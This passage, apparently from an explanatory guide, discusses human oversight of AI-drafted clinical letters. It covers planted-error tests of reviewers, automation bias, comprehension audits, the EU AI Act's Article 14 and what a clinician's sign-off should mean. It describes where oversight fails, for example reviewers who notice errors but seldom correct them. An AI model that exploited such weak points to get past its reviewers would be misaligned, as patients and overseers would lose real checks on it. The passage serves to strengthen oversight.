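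The automatic check is the best choice, but 52 catches is in the middle range, so the clinic adopts it provisionally and plants 60 more errors. The check needs to catch at least 53 of them for the interval across both rounds to be above 80%. Meanwhile, the clinic tells clinicians to look first for missing instructions, where the combined check is weakest. It keeps planting errors after the second round because clinicians may read less carefully once they are used to the software.

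The estimate of 25 faulty drafts a week is also uncertain. It is based on 20 errors in 400 drafts, so the true number could be between 16 and 38. At 38, the required catch rate would be 87%, which the clinic has only just reached. A larger audit might therefore be more useful than another round of planted errors. If the most harmful mistakes were ones that can't be found by checking the record, such as a tactless account of a prognosis, the second reviewer could be the better choice despite the cost.

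### When the review falls short

If none of the additions had worked, the clinic could have used the model only for simpler letters, or stopped using it. Managers should make such decisions before the test, because they are harder to make once staff depend on a tool.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose that independent auditors select a piece of work at an AI company and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI help. If they couldn't, they would have to pause that work, and any release that depended on it, until they could. Repeated failures would suspend their unit's authority to release anything. The proposal hasn't yet been shown to improve oversight, but a clinic could borrow the idea by asking a clinician to explain a letter they signed that morning.

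The organisation also has to make sure that a reviewer who notices a problem acts on it. The experts in *EduPanel* disagreed with many of the planted errors in an AI's ratings, yet changed only 21% of their own ratings on those items, compared with 17% on items where the AI was correct. When a reviewer flags a problem, the system should therefore hold the draft automatically until someone has checked the source.

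### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk is a legal category that includes AI used in recruitment, credit scoring and some medical devices, but probably not many tools that only draft letters. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Under a separate article, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

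Article 14 sets no required catch rate, and Bodkin and colleagues note that it doesn't specify how well overseers must understand the system. Awareness of automation bias is a poor guide to whether someone resists it. The warnings in *AI Watchdog* changed people's behaviour, but people didn't report being more aware of manipulation. The students whose AI assistant was always wrong noticed that it was unreliable but still took its advice. An organisation that wants evidence of effective oversight should measure what its reviewers catch, not only whether they have attended a course on bias.

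These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The separate labelling rule for AI-written text already applies.

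### Keeping a sign-off that catches little

Even if the automatic check in the example caught nearly everything and the clinician's reading added almost nothing, the clinic might still want a person to sign.

One reason is that a patient harmed by a wrong letter needs someone who has a duty to explain what happened and put it right, and software can't take on that duty. Being accountable may also make people check better. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions verified more and showed less automation bias.

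People also need to be able to contest a decision with someone who has the authority to change it. A signature gives them a name, but it helps only those who notice the error and complain. In Los Angeles, defendants respond in 6% of debt collection cases, so hardly anyone challenges a mistaken judgment that court staff have missed. Where the people affected rarely object, the organisation needs to catch a larger share of errors before release.

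The third reason is that a clinician may know the patient's circumstances, for example that a spouse has just died or that a relative will read the letter aloud, and can change a sentence that is accurate but cruel. Tests that plant factual errors don't measure this, so a reviewer with a low catch rate may still be improving letters in ways that matter to the people who receive them.

The strongest objection is that the signature can become a way to assign blame. In the article that the Kansas Press Association reprinted, Feigh describes what the engineer David Woods called the responsibility-authority double bind in 1985, in which automation makes the practical decisions while a person remains responsible for them. A clinician with three minutes per letter, no access to the recording and no power to delay the queue is in that position. Holding that clinician responsible for every error is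 unfair, and patients who trust the signature may overestimate how much the clinician checked.

An organisation can keep the sign-off and avoid most of these problems by stating exactly what the sign-off means. The clinician could confirm that the letter suits this patient and agree to answer questions about it, while the organisation takes responsibility for the error rate of the whole process. The clinician then needs enough time to read the letter and the authority to refuse to send it.
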